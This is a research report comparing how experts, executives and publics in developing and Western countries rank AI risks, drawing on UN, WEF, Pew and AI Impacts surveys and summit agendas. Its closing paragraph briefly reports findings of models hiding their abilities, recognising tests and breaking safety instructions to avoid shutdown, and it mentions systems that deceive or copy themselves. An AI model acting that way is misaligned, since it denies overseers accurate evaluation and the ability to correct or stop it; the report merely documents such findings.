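Experts in Africa, Latin America and Asia-Pacific all score loss of control at about 3.3, but that score reflects a different level of relative concern in each region. African experts scored nearly everything higher than WEOG experts did, by 0.28 points on average, which accounts for most of their extra concern about loss of control (0.37). Asia-Pacific experts scored loss of control 0.36 points higher than WEOG experts did, even though the two groups had the same overall average. Latin America falls in between. Asia-Pacific experts are therefore the most likely to be singling out loss of control more than Western experts do, though they still rank it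 twelfth.

African and Latin American experts both rank armed conflict first. African experts rank ownership, discrimination and information integrity next, with scores within 0.06 points of one another. These three concerns are much closer than loss of control to the African harms Orembo describes. But WEOG experts also rank all three far above loss of control, so the ordering she sees as a blind spot of the global safety agenda isn't unique to African experts.

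Experts rank unequal control and ownership of AI more consistently than any other risk on the list. It comes second or joint second in all three regions, and second among WEOG experts.

Experts' ranking of information integrity varies more by region. It comes first among Asia-Pacific and WEOG experts, fourth in Africa and sixth in Latin America. In Ipsos' survey for Google, harmful content also stood out less among Nigerians and South Africans than among Americans and Germans. These two very different samples suggest that AI-made falsehoods stand out more as a worry in the West than in Africa.

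Harm to labour is the outlier in Latin America, where it averages 3.96 and ranks eighth, compared with eleventh or twelfth in Africa, Asia-Pacific and WEOG. At most 30 people produced that average, so the difference may not reflect anything about Latin American job markets. In a random sample that small, chance could move the average by about 0.4 points in either direction. If five respondents had answered two points lower, it would have fallen to roughly 3.6, close to the African score.

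Comparing the regions' rankings with one another is revealing. The correlations below come from the UN's printed averages.

| Rank correlation | WEOG | Africa | Latin America and the Caribbean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 0.94 | – | – |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0.84 | 0.91 | – |
| Asia-Pacific | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

African experts' ranking is closer to the WEOG ranking than to the Asia-Pacific one, and the least similar pair is Latin America and Asia-Pacific. Experts outside the West therefore don't share a single order of risks. Part of this pattern comes from sample size. Small samples give noisier rankings, and WEOG has by far the largest sample, so its ranking looks slightly more similar to the others than it should. But sample size can't easily explain why Asia-Pacific experts rank human rights violations tenth and Latin American experts rank them fifth.

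### Could the sample have made the groups look alike?

The UN sorted experts by nationality, and 38 of the 173 non-WEOG nationals lived in WEOG countries. Those 38 may see AI much as their colleagues there do, which would bring the two groups' averages closer together, but the effect is modest. Even if all 38 had given exactly the average WEOG answers, the other 135 would have averaged about 3.37 on loss of control instead of 3.28, that risk would still rank 13th, and the correlation between the groups would fall from 0.93 to 0.90.

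Some countries outside WEOG are not developing countries. The UN's Asia-Pacific group includes Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and 14 of its 63 respondents came from China. The annex breaks the answers down by region, not national income, so readers can't separate these countries out from the printed figures. Excluding Asia-Pacific and Eastern Europe leaves 97 experts from Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, where most countries are low- or middle-income. Their combined ranking still has a correlation of about 0.93 with the WEOG ranking, so the agreement doesn't depend on experts from countries such as Japan and China.

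The poll is little help for individual countries. India supplied only 16 experts. The annex names just seven countries, apparently those with the most respondents, and South Africa had the fewest of these, with 11. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Indonesia probably had 11 or fewer each.

The way the UN found its experts is a harder problem, because recalculating the results can't correct for it. People in the UN's AI networks read many of the same reports, attend the same meetings and learn the same terms for risks. A Kenyan policy specialist recruited this way may have more in common with a Canadian one than with a trader in Kisumu who was refused a loan by an automated system. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* cites critics who argue that expert judgement in general tends to miss risks outside the experts' own experience. The high correlation could partly reflect agreement within the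 global AI policy community.

The list of harms also left out underuse of AI and dependence on foreign technology, although both are in the advisory body's own catalogue of risks. Experts from countries with few computing resources might have scored these far higher than Western experts would have, which would have lowered the correlation.

Answers to a free-text question hint at what the ratings left out. UN staff asked whether any particular people, groups or systems were especially likely to suffer harm, and 188 experts gave a meaningful answer. Experts mentioned the "global South" in 46 of those answers and marginalised communities in 43, more than any other group. The published chart doesn't split the answers by region, so Western experts may have been just as likely to name the Global South as experts who live there.

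### Newer polls

Two more recent expert polls have a much larger share of Western experts. *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026) draws on 54 experts, 91% of them based in Europe or North America, and covers only one kind of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study of 272 experts conducted between September and November 2025, covers more kinds of harm, but most of its participants were also Western. Of the 211 whose region was recorded, 167 were from Europe or North America, 17 from Asia, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. Two people are too few to represent Africa's experts, and the Pulse Check had 67 African participants, so the newer study can't update the African ranking.

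The 2025 results offer some clues about whether expert opinion as a whole has changed. After weapons and cyberattacks, the experts' most common top concerns were the centralisation of power (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation, surveillance and influence (22.1%). These closely resemble the harms that led the Pulse Check 18 months earlier.

Dangerous AI behaviour looks more prominent than before. The 2025 experts rated "dangerous capabilities" 3.49 out of 5 for severity, among the three highest of 24 risks and level with both weapons and cyberattacks and reckless competition between developers. The category includes systems that deceive people or spread copies of themselves. The experts also estimated a chance of about 17% that, without extra precautions, AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones would cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe could mean more than a million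 deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

Experts may have become more worried about losing control of AI since 2024, but the two polls differ too much to show it. The newer one covers the next five years instead of 18 months and measures severity instead of concern that a harm will grow. Its "dangerous capabilities" category also includes misuse by people. Any of these differences could raise the score even if no expert's views had changed.

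The UN's scientific panel on AI also draws its experts from every region. According to a United Nations press release (2026), the panel warned in its preliminary report in July that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. UN News (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as calling the risks to societies, security and the human species already "too high". Ressa takes the extreme risks seriously, but the panel's agreed text doesn't show how its African, Asian and Latin American members would each have ranked them.

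## Do business leaders and AI researchers in these countries agree?

Business leaders in Indonesia and Kenya put AI among the five biggest threats to their countries, while those in India, Nigeria and Brazil don't. AI researchers see a substantial chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, but headline figures for "AI researchers" are very weak evidence about those who work in developing countries.

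### How executives choose

The evidence on business leaders comes from the Executive Opinion Survey, published in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*. Between March and June 2025, more than 11,000 executives in 116 economies chose from a list of 34 risks the five "most likely to pose the biggest threat" to their own country in the next two years. The report ranks the risks by how many executives chose them. The list includes "adverse outcomes of artificial intelligence technologies" and, separately, "misinformation and disinformation".

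| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Cyber insecurity | Inequality | Poor public services | Economic downturn | Armed conflict |
| Kenya | Unemployment | Poor public services | Debt | Economic downturn | AI |
| Nigeria | Unemployment | Poor public services | Economic downturn | Inequality | Crime |
| Brazil | Economic downturn | Poor public services | Debt | Crime | Inflation |
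| Indonesia | Unemployment | Poor public services | AI | Economic downturn | Inflation |
| United States | Economic downturn | Poor health | Misinformation | AI | Supply chains |
| Germany | AI | Economic downturn | Infrastructure failures | Poor health | Poor public services |
| United Kingdom | Economic downturn | Poor public services | Misinformation | Labour shortages | Unemployment |

Executives in the United States and Britain rank misinformation third, but it isn't in the top five in any of the five developing countries. The split is less clear for AI, which Indonesian executives rank higher than American executives do and British executives leave out of their top five.

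The full set of 116 lists shows the same thing. AI is in the top five in 11 of about 68 developing economies (16%) and three of 22 Western ones (14%). Each list includes five of 34 risks, so the average risk appears in about 15% of lists, and AI is close to that average in both groups. Misinformation is in the top five in nine Western economies (41%) and nine developing ones (13%). That fits the Ipsos survey for Google and the UN's expert poll, where AI-made falsehoods stood out less in Africa than in the West.

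| | Economies surveyed | AI in top five | Misinformation in top five | Unemployment first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South-East Asia | 8 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 25 | 3 | 5 | 17 |
| South Asia | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 17 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Western | 22 | 3 | 9 | 0 |

Region seems to matter more than income. AI ranks first in Vietnam, third in Indonesia, and fourth in Malaysia, Thailand and the Philippines, but it doesn't reach the top five anywhere in Latin America. Four of the six Gulf states, all of them rich, also rank it in their top five. The South-East Asian results fit Gallup International's survey, in which people in the Philippines, Indonesia and Malaysia were unusually worried about losing their jobs to AI. But executives may be worried about something else, such as foreign competitors that adopt AI faster.

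### Competing with inflation, debt and crime

Brazilian executives may still consider AI a risk even though it is absent from the country's top five. Each executive can pick only five risks, and a country with high crime and heavy debt has more urgent ones. Suppose executives in two countries are equally worried about AI, and 20% in each country pick it. In the first country, the other choices are spread across the list and no other risk gets more than 19%, so AI ranks first. In the second, five other risks each get 40%, so AI ranks sixth at best and doesn't appear in the published table.

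This may partly explain why AI ranks first in Germany but isn't on Nigeria's list. The report gives only the order of the top five, not the share of executives who picked each risk, so readers can't check this explanation or tell whether AI was sixth in Nigeria or near the bottom.

These rankings still matter for policy because a finance minister in Abuja with a limited budget has to weigh AI against unemployment and inflation, as the executives did. Most of the other surveys covered so far ask people to compare AI risks only with one another. Their results can help an AI ministry decide what to work on first, but not how much of the national budget it should get.

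The list also spreads AI's harms across several items. A Kenyan executive who expects AI to eliminate call-centre jobs might choose "lack of economic opportunity or unemployment", and one who fears cloned voices might choose crime or cyber insecurity. Indian executives put cyber insecurity first, and some may have had AI-enabled attacks in mind. So a low rank for "adverse outcomes of AI" could mean that executives worry about AI mainly through its effects on other risks on the list. That item is also too broad to show which AI risk they fear, since it could cover anything from faulty software to loss of control.

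In another World Economic Forum survey, conducted between August and September 2025, academics, executives, officials and others in its network were asked to rate the severity of 33 global risks. AI ranked 30th over a two-year period. The Forum offers a similar explanation, suggesting that respondents either saw AI's harms as still distant or counted them under more immediate risks, such as armed conflict and misinformation. This panel isn't a good guide to opinion in developing countries, because 56% of its 1,302 members lived in Europe or North America and 5.6% (about 73 people) in sub-Saharan Africa.

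### Executives and the public

Executives' rankings often don't match how the public feels about AI. Brazilians were among the most concerned people in Pew's 2025 survey, but AI isn't among their executives' top five threats. Vietnam was the second most positive country in Public First's poll, but its executives named AI more often than any other threat. German executives also ranked AI first, though Germans were less likely than most Westerners to be mainly concerned about it.

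The questions differ enough to account for much of this. The polls asked how people felt about AI or whether it would make society better, while executives compared it with other threats to their country. A Vietnamese executive could expect AI to help the economy overall and still see it as the biggest source of disruption in the next two years. Executives are also richer and better informed than most people, and some will decide whether to replace workers with AI.

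The samples are also small, averaging about 95 executives per economy. If a quarter of Kenya's executives picked AI, chance alone could shift that share by about nine points in either direction, easily enough to move AI from fifth place to eighth.

Recruitment may also affect the results. Local research institutes and business schools ran the survey in many countries, but Dynata, a market research company, ran it in 12 economies, including Indonesia, the Philippines, Germany, Britain and the United States. AI ranks among the top five risks in five of those 12 economies, compared with 15 of the other 104. Dynata surveyed all three Western economies with AI in their top five. Executives in those countries may be more worried, or Dynata may reach executives who know more about technology. Dynata didn't run the survey in Vietnam or Malaysia, so recruitment can't explain the whole South-East Asian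 pattern.

### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers answer very different questions from executives, and their answers are much more alarming. The research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish in leading AI journals and conferences since 2016. It published its latest results in September 2026, from a survey it ran in December 2024.

According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. They gave an average probability of 18.3% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023.

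*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' summary page, gives no figures by region. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that in the project's earlier surveys, in 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task significantly sooner than those who took it in North America.

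That difference has lasted through three surveys, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But it only shows when people expect advanced AI to arrive, not how dangerous they think it will be. Someone who expects it soon may be more frightened, because there is less time to prepare, or may be more optimistic about the technology. "Asia" also combines China, Japan and Singapore with India and Indonesia. The comparison groups people by where they earned their first degree, so a graduate of an Indian university who now works in California counts as Asian.

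The researchers' ranking of risks is closer to that of the UN's mostly non-technical experts than their extinction estimates might suggest. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. These are the shares who answered "substantial" or "extreme" for the top five:

- AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes (86%);
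- AI systems manipulate large-scale public opinion (79%);
- AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (73%);
- authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations (73%);
- AI worsens economic inequality (71%).

The two scenarios about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals didn't make the top five. The UN's experts, both in the West and elsewhere, had also ranked misinformation near the top and loss of control near the bottom.

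The same group ranks misaligned AI fairly low, yet in the 2023 survey between 41% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment above 10%. These answers can be consistent because, as Grace and colleagues point out, "concern" can reflect how likely a scenario is, how bad it would be, or both. Researchers who consider deepfakes nearly certain and extinction unlikely can reasonably be more concerned about deepfakes while still giving extinction a 10% chance.

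On misinformation, American and British executives are closer to the researchers than executives in India, Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil or Indonesia are. But the researchers never had to choose between deepfakes and unemployment, so this doesn't show that executives in those five countries disagree with researchers about AI.

Wording also shifts researchers' forecasts by decades. In the latest survey, they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2042, but the date moved to 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large. Any comparison of researchers by region would therefore need identical questions.

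### Who counts as "AI researchers"

AI Impacts' team found that most groups it invited in 2023 took part at similar rates. That makes it less likely that uneven response rates skewed the results, but the survey still leaves out people who weren't invited. The team invited only researchers who had published at one of a few highly competitive venues. Much of the work published there needs expensive computing power, which few institutions in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia have. A specialist who tests Swahili speech recognition in Nairobi or advises Brazil's congress on AI law may never publish at those venues.

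The survey's team thinks its sample probably also under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

Expert surveys can include very few people from developing countries. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used a mostly Western panel. Its experts came from 37 countries, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, but only about 2.4% of those whose region was recorded came from Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean. If AI Impacts' latest sample had the same share, it would include about 37 researchers from those regions. If they put the chance of extinction at 50% on average instead of 18%, the overall average would rise by less than one percentage point.

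So the headline figure would be almost the same whether those researchers were terrified or unconcerned. It is reasonable evidence of what people who publish at leading AI venues think, but no evidence of whether researchers in Lagos or Jakarta agree with them.

That study's use of the Delphi method may also make a small minority harder to hear. Experts rated the risks anonymously in three rounds, and after each round they could read other experts' reasons and change their own ratings. This helps clear up misunderstandings, and anonymity reduces pressure to agree with famous colleagues. But when nearly all the reasons come from Europe and North America, an African expert has many more chances to be persuaded by Western colleagues than each of them has to be persuaded by her.

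The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the expert panel rated information, finance and national security as the sectors most vulnerable to AI risks, and rated a group of industries that includes farming and manufacturing lower. That is sensible for economies where banks and media companies already rely heavily on AI. But a panel from countries where many people farm might have given more weight to bad advice from a farming app, because a failed harvest does more damage there.

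Interview studies can be even narrower. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, from institutions including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Twenty identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees most often raised concentration of power and AI progress that accelerates out of public view.

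Concentration of power is similar to unequal control and ownership of AI, which experts in Africa, Latin America and Asia-Pacific all ranked second or joint second in the UN's poll. But a researcher in San Francisco may fear that one company will pull ahead of its rivals, while a policy specialist in Accra may fear that every company able to build advanced AI will be foreign. Automated AI research, the risk that most of Field and colleagues' interviewees stressed, wasn't among the 14 harms in the UN's poll, so experts outside the West couldn't rate it.

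## What do people in developing countries want governments to do about AI?

People in developing countries mostly want AI regulated, as people elsewhere do. They differ far more on whether they trust their own country to regulate it well, with the share who do ranging from 89% in India to 33% in Argentina. Few surveys cover what the rules should be.

People in two countries could rank job loss as the top AI risk and still want opposite policies. A Kenyan clerk who expects to lose her job to AI might want limits on automation, unemployment insurance, free retraining, or a local AI industry that creates other jobs.

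### Support for regulation

In the Melbourne study, Gillespie and colleagues found that 70% of people across 47 countries thought AI needed regulation, including a majority in almost every country. Only 43% considered their country's existing laws sufficient. At least 13% must therefore believe both that AI needs regulation and that existing laws provide enough of it.

People in emerging economies were more likely than people in advanced ones to think current AI rules and safeguards are adequate, even after the researchers controlled for age and education. They were also more confident that industry would develop and use AI in the public interest. The summary gives no percentages, so it doesn't show how large the gap is or whether most people in emerging economies think the rules are adequate.

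International regulation had clear majority support in every country. People generally preferred national regulation, or regulation shared between government and industry, to an independent AI regulator or to letting companies regulate themselves. But majorities in almost every country endorsed all of these options, so a government would learn little from the results about which to choose. The most specific demand was for laws against AI-generated misinformation, which 87% wanted. That is higher than the share who wanted AI regulation at all, perhaps because the question named a harm.

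### Whom people trust to regulate AI

In its 2025 survey, Pew asked people how much they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. Across the 25 countries, a median of 55% had some or a lot of trust in their own country, 53% in the EU, 37% in the United States and 27% in China.

| % with some or a lot of trust, 2025 | Own country | EU | United States | China | Not sure about own country |
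|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 | 3 |
| Indonesia | 74 | 58 | 54 | 64 | 10 |
| South Africa | 64 | 42 | 50 | 57 | 12 |
| Kenya | 54 | 58 | 62 | 61 | 18 |
| Nigeria | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 | 15 |
| Brazil | 36 | 26 | 35 | 32 | 19 |
| Median of nine middle-income countries | 54 | 42 | 50 | 39 | 12 |
| Median of eleven Western countries | 55 | 56 | 33 | 23 | 10 |

The two groups of countries differ mainly in how much people trust foreign regulators. People in the middle-income countries trust the United States and China more, and the EU less.

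In Indonesia, South Africa, Mexico and Turkey, more people trust China than trust the United States, by seven to 14 points. China is also four points ahead in Argentina, but that gap may be due to chance. Kenyans and Nigerians trust the two about equally. Kenya, Nigeria and Greece are the only countries where people trust all three foreign powers more than their own country.

These answers probably reflect foreign relations as much as views on AI policy. Poushter and colleagues found that in every country surveyed, people with a favourable opinion of China were more likely to trust it to regulate AI. In every country surveyed outside the United States, the same was true of people with a favourable opinion of the United States. In Turkey, 57% of people who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those who didn't. Indians' much greater trust in the United States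 than in China may therefore have little to do with either country's AI laws.

### What high trust might mean

The 89% of Indian adults who trusted India to regulate AI are hard to read as a judgement of Indian AI policy, because only 46% of adults there reported having heard of AI. At least 43% therefore trusted India to regulate AI without having reported hearing of it. 71% had "a lot" of trust, nearly twice the share in Israel, the next highest country.

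People may have been expressing general confidence in their government. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely than others to trust their country on AI. Pew's question named the country rather than the government, so national pride may also have raised the figures.

In Brazil and Indonesia, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely than those who were mainly concerned to trust their country to regulate it. The figures were 48% and 33% in Brazil, and 81% and 69% in Indonesia. Poushter and colleagues report no significant difference in India, Kenya or Nigeria, but fairly few people there were mainly excited or mainly concerned, so the survey could have missed a modest difference.

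People may also trust regulators because they have never seen one fail with AI. If low awareness of AI were the main reason for trust, Kenya should have the highest level, because 49% of Kenyans had heard nothing about AI, but its 54% is only average. Across the nine middle-income countries, the correlation between having heard nothing about AI and trusting one's own country to regulate it is about 0.4, which could easily arise by chance with so few countries. The Melbourne results also fit this explanation poorly, because the respondents in emerging economies who were more satisfied with safeguards were mostly regular users of AI. However, someone can use a chatbot every day without ever needing a regulator's help, and neither survey measured people's experience of regulation.

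Fear or politeness might also stop people from criticising the state in front of an interviewer. Pew interviewed people face to face in all nine middle-income countries, so this could have raised trust there. But median trust in one's own country was only slightly higher in the ten countries with face-to-face interviews (57%) than in the thirteen with phone interviews (55%). This is an imperfect test because people interviewed by phone also speak to an interviewer and may hold back too.

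Results from individual countries are better evidence. Nigerians interviewed in person rated their own country 33 points below the United States and China, and most Brazilians and Argentines did not say they trusted theirs. In Indonesia, Pew's 74% is almost the same as the 76% who trusted their government on AI in the Ipsos figures Stanford HAI published for 2025. Ipsos surveys Indonesians mostly online, without an interviewer, but its respondents are more connected than the general population.

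The 89% of Indians who said they trusted their own country is harder to interpret. Respondents didn't give favourable answers about every country, since only 27% trusted China, but some may have been reluctant to criticise their own. A pollster could check by having a random half of respondents enter their answers on a tablet, out of the interviewer's sight.

For most countries, general confidence in the state explains the results better than inexperience or fear does. But even sincere trust doesn't show what regulation people want. Someone who favours strict licensing of AI and someone who wants hardly any rules could both trust their government to regulate "effectively".

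### What people say after discussing AI

Ordinary polls mostly record first reactions. In a deliberative poll, people answer a survey, study briefing materials, discuss proposals in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. A control group answers both surveys without joining the discussions.

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several of these forums on AI with Meta, which owns Facebook. The lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part in the 2023 forum, which was about chatbots. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that 887 people in India, Nigeria, South Africa, Turkey and Saudi Arabia took part in the 2024 forum, which was about AI agents.

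The 2024 participants considered 19 proposals. They wanted an agent to remember their past behaviour only if they opted in, and to tell them which tasks it had done. They were more willing to let an agent help with a personal relationship if the other person knew about it. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that after discussion, fewer participants agreed that AI would make people less lonely, and fewer agreed that more proactive agents were intrusive.

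These are mostly preferences about how companies should design products. They suggest that participants valued consent and openness, but they don't show whether participants wanted governments to require either by law.

A November 2025 forum on AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees, came closer to that question. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) describes the results for 261 people in India, and a companion report by Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) covers 319 people in the United States who answered the same questions. The table shows how many supported each way of deciding how people may use the glasses in public.

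| % who support | India, before | India, after | US, before | US, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments should decide | 65 | 74 | 32 | 39 |
| People should decide for themselves | 73 | 71 | 59 | 68 |
| Companies should decide | 58 | 53 | 23 | 24 |
| The AI assistant on the glasses should decide | 62 | 50 | 22 | 20 |
| There should be no rules | 42 | 37 | 36 | 24 |

Discussion increased Indians' support for government rules for public places, and these became their most popular option. But they didn't want the state to decide everywhere. Support for government control was 71% for workplaces and schools but only 47% for private settings, down from 53%. Some participants feared that companies or the government would use footage to watch people without permission. These distinctions suggest that Indians don't simply defer to the state whenever a survey mentions it.

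Much of the American increase may have come from undecided people forming a view, with few others changing their minds. The share who gave no opinion on government rules fell from 11% to 3%, while the average rating hardly moved.

### Did discussion bring the countries closer?

Discussion brought Indians and Americans slightly closer on AI glasses, but large differences remained. The gap in support for government rules on the glasses in public was 33 points before discussion and 35 after. The gap in support for glasses that record whenever the AI chooses narrowed from 34 points to 23, as Indian support fell from 53% to 39% and American support from 18% to 16%. Across all 19 questions about present-day use, the average gap between the two countries' ratings shrank by about a tenth. The gap narrowed on 12 questions and widened on seven.

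Part of the remaining gap may come from how people answer surveys. The average Indian supported three of the five options in the table, although these largely exclude one another, while the average American supported 1.7. Comparing how each country ranked the options avoids some of this problem. The two rankings did become more similar after discussion, but with only five options this is weak evidence of convergence. Before discussion, Americans ranked having no rules second and Indians ranked it last. Afterwards, government rules and individual choice were the top two options in both countries, in opposite orders.

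The lab also asked people whether AI had a positive impact on their lives. It combined the answers to three questions, about everyday life, work and personal life, into one measure.

| % who see a positive impact | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **2023** | | |
| Brazil | 78 | 82 |
| Spain | 66 | 75 |
| Germany | 56 | 61 |
| United States | 50 | 54 |
| **2024** | | |
| Nigeria | 77 | 89 |
| Turkey | 76 | 88 |
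| Saudi Arabia | 76 | 84 |
| India | 71 | 83 |
| South Africa | 63 | 64 |
| **2025** | | |
| India | 78 | 82 |
| United States | 38 | 47 |

People became more positive in every country, though hardly at all in South Africa. Some gaps between countries narrowed, while others held steady or grew. In 2023 the gap between Brazil and Spain narrowed from 12 points to seven, but the gap between Brazil and the United States stayed at about 27 or 28 points. In 2024 the spread between the most and least positive countries grew from 15 points to 25. In 2025 the gap between India and the United States fell from 40 points to 35.

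The forums were a limited test of whether views converge across countries, because participants talked only with people from their own country. Indians and Americans considered the same proposals, but the Indians didn't hear Americans explain their distrust of government. Discussion across borders might have brought their views closer or hardened their differences.

The forums also have weaknesses as evidence of national opinion. Stanford describes the Indian sample as representative, but 63% of its members lived in cities, 62% were men and 45% were graduates. The Indian report omits the control group's later answers, so readers can't tell how much opinion would have changed without discussion. About half of the Indian participants agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. The process also didn't teach people much about how AI works. The share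 of Indian participants who knew what kind of data large language models use was 17% before and 16% after.

Meta also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells AI glasses. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials, which listed arguments for and against each proposal. But a forum on consumer products may make people think about privacy and convenience more than about unemployment or war, so its results can't show which risks they would rank first.

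In another forum, in November 2025, six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, consulted 503 people in India and the United States about AI agents. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants were cautious about using agents for risky medical or financial tasks, but more open to it if the user had to give final approval. In both countries, participants preferred agents adapted to their culture, and they wanted developers to ask users about their preferences rather than guess from location or language. The preference for cultural adaptation fits young Africans' complaints about "Americanised" tools. The summary shows some agreement between the two countries, but it doesn't give results from before and after discussion, so readers can't tell whether discussion produced that agreement.

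The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, covers far more countries. Its Global Dialogues use an AI-based interface to ask people what they think and why. The project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that more than 6,000 people in 70 countries took part over seven rounds. That averages fewer than 100 people per country across all the rounds, which may be enough to describe broad global patterns but is too few to show what people in most of the countries want.

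## Would broader participation change what AI governance puts first?

Broader participation would probably add subjects to the AI agenda without removing loss of control. Giving experts outside the West more weight in the UN's poll barely changes the order of the risks. Access and development have received far more attention at summits and UN meetings since 2023, but broader participation is only one possible reason. The choice of host better explains the most visible change, at the Delhi summit of 2026.

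### Reweighting the experts

Half of the 348 experts in the UN's poll were nationals of WEOG countries, but only 29 of the UN's 193 member states, or 15%, belong to that group. One way to imitate broader participation is to let the WEOG experts' scores count for 15% of each average instead of half:

*new average = 0.15 × WEOG average + 0.85 × other experts' average*

The table applies this to three of the 14 harms, using the averages that the United Nations published.

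| Harm | Calculation | Average at 50% WEOG | Average at 15% WEOG | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use by states in armed conflict | 0.15 × 4.03 + 0.85 × 4.20 | 4.12 | 4.17 | 2nd to 1st |
| Damage to information integrity | 0.15 × 4.28 + 0.85 × 4.13 | 4.21 | 4.15 | 1st to 2nd |
| Unintended autonomous actions, including loss of control | 0.15 × 2.95 + 0.85 × 3.28 | 3.12 | 3.23 | 13th, no change |

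Military use of AI overtakes damage to information once the WEOG share falls below about 22%, and the other 12 harms keep their places. The swap means little because the two harms end up 0.02 points apart, and chance alone could easily move either score by more than that.

The order stays the same because the two groups mostly agreed. Cutting the WEOG share by 35 percentage points moves each score by 0.35 times the gap between the two groups' scores. The largest gap, for inaccurate output in critical fields, is 0.35 points, so no score moves by more than about 0.12.

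Loss of control cannot rank above 13th under any mixture of the two groups, because to reach 12th it would have to pass harm to labour, which both groups rate higher. A larger share of WEOG experts would, if anything, lower its rank, and it drops to last when they make up more than about 77% of the total.

An even split may understate how Western the agenda has been. Of the seven countries that had joined every initiative in the UN's count, all but Japan belong to WEOG. If WEOG's share falls from six-sevenths to 15%, military use rises from third to first and loss of control rises from last to 13th, but no harm moves more than two places.

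### What the calculation can't test

Experts could rate only the harms on the list, which left out dependence on foreign technology, lack of access to AI and poor performance in local languages. If the list had included dependence on foreign technology, and WEOG experts had scored it 3.5 and the others 4.5, it would have ranked fifth in an evenly split sample and first with a 15% WEOG share. The assumed one-point gap is generous, at nearly three times the largest gap in the real poll. Still, adding one omitted harm could change the ranking more than all of the reweighting.

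The result also depends on which countries join. If the 85% from outside WEOG were all Asia-Pacific experts, damage to information would stay first and military use would fall to fourth, just behind malicious use by criminals and terrorists. If they were all African experts, military use would rank clearly first at 4.39, followed by unequal ownership of AI at 4.26. Loss of control would rank 13th in both cases.

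Averages also don't show how much a government would give up for a priority. Suppose every delegation scores biased AI at 4, while half score dependence on foreign technology at 5 and half at 3. Both risks average 4, but the delegations that gave dependence a 5 might refuse to sign anything that ignores it, which could affect a negotiation more than everyone's moderate concern about bias.

Nobody sets an agenda by averaging concern. WEOG experts ranked loss of control last in May 2024, only six months after a British-hosted summit had made it a central subject. The poll covered harms in the next 18 months and reached mostly policy specialists, which accounts for some of the mismatch. But if the summit's agenda had followed Western experts' average concern, it would have started with misinformation.

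### From Bletchley to Geneva

The United Kingdom called its November 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park the AI Safety Summit. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments concentrated on the danger that people might misuse or lose control of the most capable general-purpose models, and they singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also mentioned bias, privacy and support for developing countries' own AI capacity, but their plan for joint work was about safety. The nations at Bletchley commissioned the series of scientific reviews that includes the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

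India called its summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit. It was the first in the series to take place in the Global South, according to a May 2026 policy brief from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. By March, 92 countries had signed the New Delhi Declaration, which has seven themes:

- democratising AI resources;
- economic growth and social good;
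- secure and trusted AI;
- AI for science;
- access for social empowerment;
- human capital development;
- resilient, innovative and efficient AI systems.

Safety had gone from the main subject to one of seven themes, and none of the seven titles mentions the most advanced models or catastrophic harm. But the risk of losing control did come up in Delhi, where UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the UN's new scientific panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality", according to Space Daily.

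Of that panel's 40 members, 15 come from WEOG countries, ten from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. WEOG's 38% share is still more than double its share of UN member states, but the panel is much more mixed than the group of countries that shaped the earlier initiatives.

The United Nations panel still gave loss of control a prominent place in its preliminary report of July 2026. It concluded that the risk grows significantly as AI agents become more independent, and that current oversight can't adequately manage it. The panel pointed to models that hide their abilities or recognise when someone is testing them, and to laboratory cases in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid a shutdown.

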